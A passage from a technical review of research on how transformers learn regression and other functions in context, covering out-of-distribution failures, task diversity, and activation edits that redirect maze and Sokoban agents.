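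The most relevant test of preconditioning used badly scaled inputs. The variance was 100 in half of the 20 directions and 1 in the other half, and the directions changed at random with every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could work. A network trained on this data still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, about as many as on ordinary inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The network must therefore have derived its correction from the prompt.

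It is less clear which method the network uses. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, shows the same steady correspondence with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers, but their construction performs one iteration per layer, so it can't be what the trained layers do. They mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method, which suggests that GD++ and the second-order account may be compatible.

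They tested each network on the distribution it was trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle covariate shift. Newton's method converges only if its first guess suits the data. In one dimension, the guess must be less than twice the correct value. The construction sets the first guess to $\alpha S$, with $\alpha$ stored in the weights, so a network can depend on the scale of its training inputs even though it computes its preconditioner from the prompt. The guess of 0.1 above corresponds to $\alpha = 0.02$. If the inputs triple, $S$ becomes 45 and the first guess becomes 0.9, about 40 times the correct value of 1/45, so the iterations diverge.

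### Similar on ordinary prompts, different elsewhere

Usman Anwar and colleagues (2024) perturbed prompts to mislead a trained transformer. These prompts transferred poorly to transformers that differed only in their random training seed and to classical algorithms for the same problem. If two networks had both learned least squares exactly, a prompt that misled one would mislead the other equally.

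The result suggests that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary prompts can use different routines. Training rewards good answers only on the training prompts, so the random seed may determine what a network does on other prompts. It is therefore risky to conclude that transformers in general have learned a particular algorithm from a close match on the training distribution. The second-order account is supported by this kind of evidence.

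### When the network leaves its training range

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025, later revised), Naim, Bolte and Asher measured how far the learned routine extends. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6, using noiseless polynomials in one variable with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. In the main test, they kept the inputs in that range and widened the range of the coefficients. The examples still determined the polynomial, so ordinary polynomial regression remained exact.

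| Range of coefficients | Squared error, degree 1 | Error relative to always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (training) | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 |

The other degrees gave similar results. Naim and colleagues call the failure a cliff. Doubling the range multiplies the relative error by about a thousand, but the network still captures 98% of the variation there, and the decline after that is more gradual.

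They argue that a network running a standard regression algorithm wouldn't fail like this, and for changes in the coefficients they are right. Gradient descent, Newton's method and least squares all give a prediction proportional to the labels, so multiplying every label by 5 multiplies the prediction by 5 and leaves the relative error unchanged. When they tested the network for this proportionality, its predictions grew much more slowly than the labels. The one-layer linear transformer's predictions are proportional to the labels by construction, so the larger network is narrower in this respect.

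The argument is weaker for changes in the inputs, because gradient descent with a stored step size also breaks down when the inputs grow. In one of the paper's several tests of this kind, the inputs had 10 entries and a small random neural network generated the labels. Tripling the range of the inputs raised the relative error from 0.23 to 0.77, about as much as multiplying the labels by ten did (0.79).

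In another, a network trained on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1 failed on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. A stored preconditioner would fail here too. A one-layer rule can fit a line with an intercept by treating the constant 1 as an extra input entry. In $C$, which doesn't subtract averages, this entry is positively correlated with $x$ on the first interval and negatively correlated on the second. If the rule kept its correction for the first interval and received a long prompt from the second, it would predict $3 - 5x$ when the true line is $1 + x$.

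### Two proposed mechanisms

Naim and colleagues attribute the failure partly to output saturation, in which predictions level off at fixed values as the query input moves away from the training range. Standard transformers normalize each token one last time before reading out the answer, which caps the length of the vector passed to the output stage. Naim and colleagues prove that this gives the prediction a fixed maximum size, whatever the prompt contains. No label in the degree-1 training data exceeds 2, so little in training pushes the network to allow for larger answers.

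The other mechanism is attention concentrating on a few examples. Softmax weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a large score can crowd out the rest. Among 40 tokens, a token whose score is 5 higher than every other gets at least 79% of the weight, and one whose score is 10 higher gets more than 99%. The effective number of tokens measures this concentration. It is 1 if a single token gets all the weight and equals the number of tokens if all get the same. When the query input was drawn from a range nine times wider than in training, this number fell to about 1.8 in the first layer, leaving the layer too little information to fit even a line reliably.

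Fixing either mechanism doesn't prevent the failure. A network trained without the final normalization did as well as the original inside the training range and about as badly outside it (an error of 5.11, against 4.29 for the original, with coefficients between −5 and 5), so the original network wasn't simply clipping a correct answer. Flattening the attention weights, either after training or throughout it, didn't help, and neither did replacing the softmax with linear attention or several other alternatives.

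The evidence for attention concentration is also indirect. The measurements used unusual query inputs and ordinary examples, whereas the main failure appears with unusual coefficients and ordinary inputs. A network with neither attention nor final normalization, which averages a learned summary of the examples, also failed. Its error reached 2.27 for coefficients between −3 and 3, more than three times the transformer's. Saturation does limit standard transformers, but a more general cause seems likely. When a flexible network has learned to approximate a regression rule over some range, there is no particular reason to expect it to follow the rule outside that range.

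Training on a wider range of values lets the network stay accurate over a wider range, but still a limited one. A network trained with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 on a test where the original network's error was 4.29. But its error reached 1.61 with coefficients between −10 and 10, and it was less accurate than the original on the original's training range.

The most robust network in the paper is a hybrid with the fitting rule built in. Its transformer sees only the inputs and turns each of them into a list of features. A fixed formula then fits the labels to these features by ridge regression, which inverts a matrix computed from the prompt. With coefficients between −10 and 10, the hybrid's error was 0.08, compared with 27.06 for the ordinary transformer. The hybrid copes with larger coefficients because squared error and a fixed penalty are built into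 its architecture. This makes it more general over tasks but not over goals, since no prompt could make it minimize absolute error instead.

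## The function class, and how varied training widens it

The hybrid network can fit any weighted sum of the features that its transformer computes. An ordinary transformer also has a function class, the set of functions it can fit, but no designer specifies it. The class depends on the architecture and on the functions used in training.

### One network for each kind of function

After studying linear functions, Garg and colleagues trained separate networks on three harder kinds of function, all with inputs of 20 numbers. The sparse linear functions have only three nonzero coefficients. The decision trees check the signs of four entries of the input, one after another, and return the number stored at the end of the path. The small neural networks have a single hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. The table gives squared errors, scaled so that always answering 0 has an error of 1.

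| Functions | Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same shape, trained on the examples) |

The transformer has a striking lead over XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, and Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might one day extract a new algorithm from such a network. But the comparison is uneven because every tree in the transformer's training split its inputs at zero, whereas XGBoost had to work out where to split. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31. Some of the remaining gap may come from other regularities of the training trees, such as their fixed depth.

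The network trained on small neural networks could also fit linear functions, which nobody had trained it on. Its errors were 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 with 20, 50 and 100 examples. A small neural network trained on the same examples had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003, while least squares is exact from 20 examples onwards. This transfer is less surprising than it looks, because

$$w \cdot x = \operatorname{ReLU}(w \cdot x) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-w \cdot x),$$

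so every linear function is itself a small neural network with two hidden units. The transformer found the linear functions inside its own class, about as slowly as a method that searches the whole class. It did not switch to least squares.

The linear network failed when all the inputs in a prompt tripled, but its error rose little when only the query input changed, to twice its size or a sixteenth of it.

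### Gradient descent on a whole function

These experiments measure accuracy but don't show how a transformer could fit a curve. The gradient step that linear attention computes can only produce straight lines, because it weights each label by the dot product $x_i \cdot x_q$. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) replaces the dot product with a kernel, a function $K(u, v)$ that scores how similar two inputs are, with the dot product as the simplest case.

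Gradient descent then adjusts an entire function $f$ instead of a list of coefficients. Starting from $f = 0$, each step is

$$f(u) \leftarrow f(u) + \eta \sum_i r_i\, K(x_i, u), \qquad r_i = y_i - f(x_i).$$

Every example adds its own similarity curve to $f$, in proportion to its residual. The function may bend sharply, but it remains a weighted sum of the curves $K(x_i, \cdot)$, so a step changes the prediction at any input by an amount that depends only on the residuals and the kernel. The trick of changing the labels therefore still works, and a layer can take the step through

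$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta \sum_i r_i\, K(x_i, x_j)$$

without storing $f$ anywhere.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The table shows where the descent ends up with four kernels.

| Kernel $K(u, v)$ | Fitted function | Prediction for an input of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $uv$ | $0$ | 0 |
| $\operatorname{ReLU}(uv)$ | $\lvert u \rvert$ | 2 |
| $e^{uv}$ | $(e^{u} + e^{-u})/(e + e^{-1})$ | 2.44 |
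| $(uv)^2$ | $u^2$ | 4 |

The straight line can't fit both examples, so it stays at zero. The other three functions fit both exactly, so they all have zero squared error, and their predictions differ only because their kernels differ. The kernel is part of the attention layer, so the architecture and weights determine it.

Cheng and colleagues study random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution whose kernel determines how strongly a function's values at two inputs vary together. They prove that if the attention layers use the same kernel, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers grows. They also prove that, under a constraint on the value matrix, the training loss has zero gradient at the weights that implement this procedure, and they report that training consistently reaches these weights.

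To test the match, Cheng and colleagues generated data with linear, ReLU and exponential kernels and trained transformers whose attention used each of these functions. Of the three, the matching attention was the most accurate on each kind of data, but softmax attention sometimes did better on the exponential data. Three softmax layers beat three exponential ones when the prompt had at least six examples, but with six examples and five or more layers, exponential attention was more accurate. They suspect that softmax makes faster progress per layer but uses the examples less efficiently.

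A network with one linear head and one exponential head did as well on each kind of data as the one-headed network whose kernel matched that data. From their theory of such combinations, Cheng and colleagues conclude that a single multi-head transformer can be nearly optimal over a large class of data, even when the kind of data isn't known in advance. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they retrained the network for each dataset. The same architecture could implement either kernel, but training determined how much each head contributed.

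### Features and kernels that training stores

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use attention differently in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*. In their construction, the early layers compute features of each input, such as the powers $1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d$, and a final linear attention layer fits the labels to those features. Fitting a polynomial is then the same problem as fitting a linear function of several inputs.

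The early layers use ReLU attention to multiply entries together, which produces the powers exactly. The number of layers grows only logarithmically with the degree. The construction can also produce splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces, and with enough features it can approximate a wide range of continuous functions. Its main drawback is that, unlike practical transformers, it needs more attention heads as the prompt gets longer.

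The last layer is again a single linear layer with a stored preconditioner, now for the features. It is therefore also weak under covariate shift, and it only approximates least squares. Least squares recovers a polynomial of degree 4 exactly from five noiseless examples, but the bound on the construction's squared error shrinks only as $1/n$ for a prompt of $n$ examples.

Hsu and colleagues trained networks on random polynomials of degree 4 and found that test error fell with longer prompts and more training data, as their theory predicts. With more training prompts, it fell faster than the bound requires. But ordinary softmax networks did about as well as networks with the theory's architecture, so the accuracy is compatible with the feature account but doesn't show that trained networks compute powers of $x$.

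More direct evidence comes from Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, who compared trained attention scores with the kernel that an ideal method would use. Their linear functions had five inputs, but the coefficients always had the form $w = W\beta$, with a fixed $5 \times 2$ matrix $W$ for every task and two numbers $\beta$ that changed from task to task. A method that knows $W$ has to find two unknowns instead of five. Its kernel first reduces each input to the two combinations that matter:

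$$K(x_q, x_i) = (W^\top x_q)^\top \left(W^\top X^\top X W\right)^{-1} (W^\top x_i),$$

where here $X$ has one row per example.

Shen and colleagues trained a transformer on such tasks and measured how the scores in its last layer correlated with several kernels on prompts of 16 examples. They then repeated the experiment with curved functions that also depended on only two fixed combinations of the five inputs. The ideal kernel for these functions is a Gaussian that gives an example more weight the closer it is to the query along the two relevant directions.

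| Kernel | Correlation, linear tasks | Correlation, curved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two relevant directions | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Linear, all directions | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian, two relevant directions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian, all directions | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In both experiments, the kernels restricted to the relevant directions matched the attention scores better, so the scores probably reflect structure that the training tasks share. The evidence for a particular algorithm is weaker, because on the linear tasks the scores matched the wrong kind of kernel (0.64) almost as well as the right one (0.66), and both correlations varied a lot between prompts.

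Shen and colleagues call the kernel adaptive, but it adapts during training, since $W$ is part of the network's weights and the prompt supplies only $X$ and the labels. A network that has learned to ignore three of five directions will need fewer examples for tasks like those in training, but it should do badly on a function that depends on those three directions.

### Functions of unknown smoothness

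A network can also leave some of this choice to the prompt. Smooth functions change gradually, so a few examples reveal a lot about the values in between, while rough functions need many more examples. Statisticians measure smoothness by a number $\alpha$, roughly how many times a function can be differentiated. For functions of one variable, the best achievable squared error with $n$ noisy examples shrinks about as fast as

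$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + 1)}.$$

Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples bring this to 0.01 for $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.004 for $\alpha = 2$. Averaging over too wide a neighbourhood blurs a rough function, and averaging over too narrow a neighbourhood wastes data on a smooth one, so a good method has to know or infer $\alpha$.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study transformers that are trained on tasks with a mixture of smoothness levels and are not told the level of any task. They prove that a large enough transformer, trained on enough data, achieves the optimal rate for each level in the mixture. The result also covers functions that depend on a few combinations of the inputs, and the number of combinations can vary too. In their experiments, a network trained on a mixture had lower error on smoother test functions,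 as the theory predicts.

The proof treats the network as an approximation to the posterior mean. This is the average of the predictions made by functions in the training distribution, weighted by how plausible each function is given the examples in the prompt. The network needs no separate step to choose $\alpha$, because examples from a smooth function make smooth functions more plausible. The theorem doesn't identify the circuit that approximates the posterior mean, and it assumes that training finds the best weights in the whole class of networks.

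So the prompt can settle the smoothness of the function as well as its shape. The menu of smoothness levels still comes from training.

### How many functions training must contain

A network that has seen only a short list of functions has an alternative to fitting. It can store the list and use the prompt to work out which item it is looking at. If the list contains the coefficient vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$ in equal proportions and the labels have normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate for the training tasks is

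$$\hat{w} = \sum_k p_k\, w_k, \qquad p_k \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i (y_i - w_k \cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

Each stored vector gets a weight based on how well it fits the examples. Suppose each vector is a single coefficient, and the list contains only 1 and 3. On a long prompt from a function with coefficient 2.9, the estimate moves to 3, which is nearly right. On a prompt from a function with coefficient 10, it also moves to 3, and more examples don't help.

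Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a threshold in the number of training tasks. With fewer tasks, their transformers behaved like the estimator described earlier and failed on new tasks. With more, they behaved like ridge regression, which treats all coefficient vectors as possible, even though using the stored list would have given a lower training error.

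Garg and colleagues found that a network trained on 10,000 distinct functions did nearly as well as one trained on 32 million, and that as few as 1,000 were enough for it to learn something useful about new functions. Prompts had to be more varied than functions, since a network trained on a fixed set of complete prompts needed about 100,000 to show any real ability and a million to come close to its best.

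Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal workings of networks on both sides of such a threshold, using sequence prediction instead of regression. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence comes from one chain, and each chain has its own table of probabilities for moving between ten states.

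A general way to predict what follows state A is to find the earlier occurrences of A in the sequence and count what came next. A memorizing network instead stores the $K$ tables, uses the sequence to identify the chain, and retrieves its table. Memorizing needs a shorter sequence but doesn't work for chains outside the set.

Gibson and colleagues traced which components each strategy uses by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The two strategies use different circuits. In the general strategy, the first attention layer attaches to each state a record of the previous state, and the second looks up earlier positions that match the current state. In the memorizing strategy, the network pools information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which later layers use to retrieve the table.

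The outcome depends on two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the network memorizes. Between the two, the general circuit forms first, but further training replaces it with the memorizing circuit, because memorizing still lowers the training loss. Above the second, the network remains general. Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to capacity, since the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve so many tables.

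These tasks are Markov chains, so the numbers won't carry over to regression. But the mechanism is a reason not to infer a model's strategy from good performance on its training tasks, or assume that a general solution will survive more training. Both circuits also adapt to their context. The memorizing one performs a form of algorithm selection, but it selects among stored tables instead of stored algorithms.

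### How widely the training functions spread

Even a large set of training functions may all be alike. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the functions spread by controlling the direction of the coefficient vector $w$. They drew the training vectors from a cap of the unit sphere around a fixed central direction. A cap with a half-angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

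Goddard and colleagues trained twelve 10-layer transformers on functions with 10 coefficients, using prompts of 50 examples. They trained one network for each cap size from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on narrow bands of directions at every distance from the centre. Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside their cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well in every direction, including directions outside their cap.

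The threshold stayed near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers, and for problems with as few as three coefficients. The threshold in the number of tasks, by contrast, rises with the number of coefficients. The 120° threshold rose to about 135° when the researchers added noise to the labels or used a yes-or-no version of the task. When the target functions were small neural networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters.

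This result is less impressive if the network has already seen most of the sphere. A 120° cap covers three quarters of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. So the first fully general network in the main experiment had trained on most of the possible directions. But the threshold is the same in three dimensions, where a quarter of the directions are missing, so the share covered doesn't explain it.

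A rule whose predictions are proportional to the labels would have needed a smaller training range. If such a rule fits $w$, it also fits $-w$, because reversing all the labels reverses the prediction. Training on half the sphere, or 90°, would therefore be enough to cover all of it. Linear attention has this property built in, whereas the transformers in this experiment evidently had to learn it or something like it.

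Goddard and colleagues also point out that networks trained on caps of 45° or more beat the ideal Bayesian estimator outside the cap. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the estimator's prior restricts $w$ to the cap, so at best it picks the nearest vector there. For a 45° cap and a test direction 175° from the centre, that vector is 130° from the true one, and the expected squared error is $2 - 2\cos 130^\circ \approx 3.3$, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

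Specialized networks have a compensating advantage on short prompts. Those trained on caps up to about 90° had lower errors than least squares inside their cap, because training had already narrowed down the likely answers. On long prompts, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Networks trained on small caps also went through an intermediate stage in which they used only the part of each input that lies along the cap's centre. This shortcut works fairly well on a narrow cap because the central direction accounts for most of every $w$, with at least 93% of its squared length in a 15° cap.

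To see how the spread and number of training tasks interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks, covering every combination of the twelve caps with ten task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted a network as general if its normalized error was below 0.01. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks generalized only within the cap when it was small, and everywhere when it was large. Neither kind of diversity made up for a severe lack of the other.

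### Tasks that training never touched

The cap experiments don't show that a network trained on varied enough tasks can handle any linear function, because they leave out coefficient vectors orthogonal to all those in training. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested transformers on such vectors in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, and the transformers failed. Goddard and colleagues, who discuss this result, suggest that these tasks are too dissimilar from the training tasks, since the inner product that measures their similarity is zero.

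The single linear attention layer shows how the failure can arise. It predicts $x_q \cdot P b$, where $b$ is the average of the products $y_i x_i$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, $b$ is a noisy estimate of $w$. Suppose every $w$ in training lies in one plane. The components of $b$ outside the plane are then only sampling noise, so the best $P$ sets them to zero. When a test $w$ is orthogonal to the plane, this $P$ removes the signal, and on a long prompt the layer predicts close to 0.

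A cap doesn't cause this problem, however narrow it is. Its vectors tilt away from the centre in every direction, so training favours a $P$ that keeps all of those directions.

The theory of Ma and colleagues makes the role of overlap more precise. For a network trained on one distribution of tasks and tested on another, they bound the expected squared error in excess of the unavoidable noise by

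$$4R\,\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2 \times (\text{error of the posterior mean on the test tasks}).$$

Here $R$ bounds the size of the functions, $\mathcal{E}$ is how far the trained network falls short of the posterior mean on the training distribution, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If the test tasks are sampled at random from a subset that makes up 1% of the training distribution, $\chi^2 + 1$ equals 100 and the first term is ten times as large as it would be without the shift. Training a larger network on more data reduces $\mathcal{E}$, which can offset this increase.

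If the test tasks cannot appear in training, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This is true of Hill, Eyre and Creager's orthogonal tasks, but also of the directions outside Goddard and colleagues' caps, where the networks succeeded above 120°. Overlap is therefore sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary for success. It remains unexplained why networks extend their routine to some missing tasks and not others, and Goddard and colleagues leave an analytic theory of the transition to future work.

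Researchers can also vary the training tasks deliberately. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from one image-classification dataset by multiplying the images by random matrices and shuffling the labels. A transformer could no longer rely on what a particular digit looks like and had to learn the link between images and labels from the prompt. Transformers trained on enough of these tasks could classify images from datasets not seen in training, while networks trained on fewer tasks memorized. The random matrices supply the coverage that Hill, Eyre and Creager's training tasks lacked, because across tasks the inputs vary in every direction.

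Transformers generalize less well when the form of the function changes. Goddard and colleagues describe work by Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni in which the rule connecting inputs to labels changed between training and test. The transformers largely failed to generalize, even after training on a diverse set of tasks. Varied training seems to help mostly with the kinds of variation that the training tasks include.

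### More functions under the same criterion

In these results, "general" means general over functions. The procedure that Cheng and colleagues describe lowers the sum of squared residuals whichever kernel it uses, and the last layer of Hsu and colleagues' construction approximates least squares whatever the features are. In Ma and colleagues' theory, the posterior mean is the best answer because training penalizes squared error. If training penalized absolute error, the best answer would be the posterior median.

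In the earlier example with the labels 0, 0 and 9 at the input $x = 1$, functional gradient descent gives the squared-error answer, 3, with any of the four kernels in the table above. At $x = 2$, the kernels give predictions of 6, 6, 8.15 and 12. A user who wanted the median at $x = 1$, which is 0, couldn't get it from any of these kernels, and a richer function class wouldn't help.

One result from Garg and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a transformer on 32 million different linear functions, all without noise, and then added noise to the labels in its prompts. It closely followed least squares, although ridge regression is better for noisy labels. Training had not taught it to penalize large coefficients, because a penalty would not have helped on any of those functions.

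Wentworth argued that training on varied tasks favours general components. The experiments support his claim for functions, provided the variety passes a threshold and covers the right directions. They are weak evidence for a search that accepts new goals, because none of these studies varied the criterion from one prompt to the next.

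## Redirecting a trained network, and the tests that would decide

Varied training shows what a network learns while the loss stays the same. Researchers can also examine an in-context optimizer by redirecting a trained network, either with an unfamiliar kind of prompt or by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They have tried both, though apparently never with a new loss.

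### A forecasting network used for regression

In their follow-up paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next item of a sequence. In the simplest case, each item is a vector $s_t$, and the next is $s_{t+1} = W s_t$ plus noise. The matrix $W$ is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors, and it is different for each sequence. The first layer joins each item to the one before it, and later layers fit a linear map from the earlier item of each pair to the later one.

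The researchers tested a trained seven-layer network on regression prompts without changing its weights. Each prompt alternated inputs and labels, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, with independent inputs and $y_i = W x_i$. The network's error fell as the prompts got longer, although its training had never included labelled examples.

It stayed above the error of a proper regression method, because the old routine was still running. That routine pairs every item with its successor, so it also fits the pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, which are meaningless. With the earlier examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the prompt reads 1, 2, 2, 4, and the middle pair is $(2, 2)$. Least squares on all three pairs gives

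$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4}{1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = \frac{14}{9} \approx 1.56$$

instead of 2.

Longer prompts don't remove this bias. In the experiment, labels were as large as inputs and almost half of all pairs were false. The false pairs average out in the numerator, but they add as much to the denominator as the true pairs do. A least-squares fit to all the pairs therefore approaches $W/2$, whose squared error is a quarter of that from always answering 0. Von Oswald and colleagues ran such a fit as a control, and its error curve resembled the network's. Both curves rose briefly before falling, as the errors of large language models sometimes do.

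The researchers improved the network's performance a lot by inserting a separator token after each label and tuning the numbers in that token while the network's weights stayed frozen. Adding a tuned prefix at the start of the prompt improved performance further, mainly on the first few examples. The network could also learn two regression tasks presented one after the other, which it had never been trained to do.

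Von Oswald and colleagues say that the learned algorithm can be repurposed without retraining. This holds for the prompt format, since the network had not been trained on prompts of separate examples, but they did not give the optimizer a new goal. It still minimized squared error over linear maps, and the new tasks drew $W$ from the same distribution as the training sequences.

Theory suggests that some of the routine's settings may not transfer even that far. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues, studies a one-layer linear model trained on sequences in which $W$ changes the phase of each entry but never its size. The model learns a single gradient step, with the same step size for every sequence. If the first item of a sequence has normally distributed entries, the model's predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct size,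 regardless of the sequence's length.

The fifth comes from the same compromise as in the earlier example of a single layer trained on varied inputs. The best correction the layer can store is again $\mathbb{E}[m^2]/\mathbb{E}[m^3]$, where $m$ is now the squared size of an entry. For a normally distributed entry with variance 1, this is $3/15 = 1/5$. When the first item has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, $m$ doesn't vary and the model predicts correctly.

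A layer trained on long regression prompts with the same normal inputs would store a correction of 1. So the two kinds of training lead to the same form of routine, but with step sizes that differ by a factor of five. If the forecasting layer were used for regression, its answers would be a fifth of the right size, even without the false pairs. A deeper network, such as the one von Oswald and colleagues reused, can correct for the inputs it receives, so it needn't have this problem.

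### When the task changes partway through a prompt

A user might also want to redirect a network in the middle of a prompt. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, with only one function in each prompt. They then tested the networks on prompts of up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked for a prediction on the quadratic function. They also tested the switch from quadratic to linear.

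Earlier examples interfered with later predictions. The error rose with the number of linear examples and fell with the number of quadratic ones, though each additional quadratic example helped less than the last. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always close to zero.

An ordinary regression method would also show this "stickiness", so it isn't necessarily a failure to optimize. Suppose a method fits a sum of linear and quadratic terms to the whole prompt, and a share $p$ of the examples is linear. With many examples, the best fit is $p$ times the linear function plus $1 - p$ times the quadratic one. Its error on a quadratic query, relative to always answering 0, is about $2p^2$. Twenty linear examples followed by twenty quadratic ones give 0.5, whereas five followed by twenty give 0.08. Here too, the error falls with diminishing returns as quadratic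 examples are added. Rød and colleagues leave the comparison with such closed-form methods to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether the networks recover more or less slowly than least squares would.

Networks trained only on linear functions in the first half of training and only on quadratic ones in the second half recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratic examples. Networks trained on a random mixture from the start recovered slowest. But the networks that recovered fastest were much worse when the prompt switched to linear examples, which Rød and colleagues interpret as forgetting. Part of these networks' advantage may therefore be a bias towards quadratic functions rather than a better ability to adapt to a switch.

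The network needs some way to discount old examples here. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) builds one into the architecture. Each layer fits a linear map to all previous tokens by regularized least squares, and a "forget gate" computed from the current token reduces the weight of everything before it. With a constant gate of 0.9, a token 20 places back has a weight of about 0.12. In the regression calculation above, this gate would reduce the error after twenty examples of each kind from 0.5 to roughly 0.02.

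The largest of these language models has a billion parameters, and it predicts text better than earlier recurrent networks of the same size. The designers built squared error into every layer, and the prompt can change only what the layer fits and how much each token counts. A broadly useful model can evidently contain a narrow inner optimizer, because the model's other components determine which regression problem the optimizer solves.

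### Moving the goal in a maze network

We have to look outside regression for a case in which an internal edit changed where a system was heading. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network, a type designed for images, that had learned by trial and error to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Alexander Turner, who co-wrote the formal definition of retargetability given earlier, proposed and supervised the project.

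In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads competently for the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that are active near the cheese. To check what these channels do, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

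They then set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, at the position in one channel corresponding to a chosen square. The network often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

Mini and colleagues measure success by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigns to each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, not the rates at which the network reaches the target. If each step on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.65, the network has about a 1.3% chance of walking the path without a wrong move, although it can make a mistake and still arrive.

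The edits also had clear limits:

- Moving the real cheese redirected the network better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.
- Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were hard to reach, though the edit still improved the chances of reaching them.
- The researchers removed the cheese for these measurements, so the edit didn't have to compete with a visible goal.

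It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal or its information about the maze. In a related experiment, the researchers subtracted the activations that the cheese produces, and the network often behaved as if there were no cheese. An edit that made the network detect cheese in a new place would leave its goal of reaching cheese unchanged.

The distinction may not matter by Wentworth's standard, because either way the edit gives the network a new destination. But then the only possible goals are squares in a maze. The edit is closer to changing the regression network's labels than to changing its loss.

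### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited something more like a search. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. The agent is a recurrent network that does several rounds of computation before each move. It has no built-in simulator of the game or planning algorithm.

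Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together these predictions form a plan for the whole board. The plan extends forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it improves if the agent has to stand still for a few steps before it moves.

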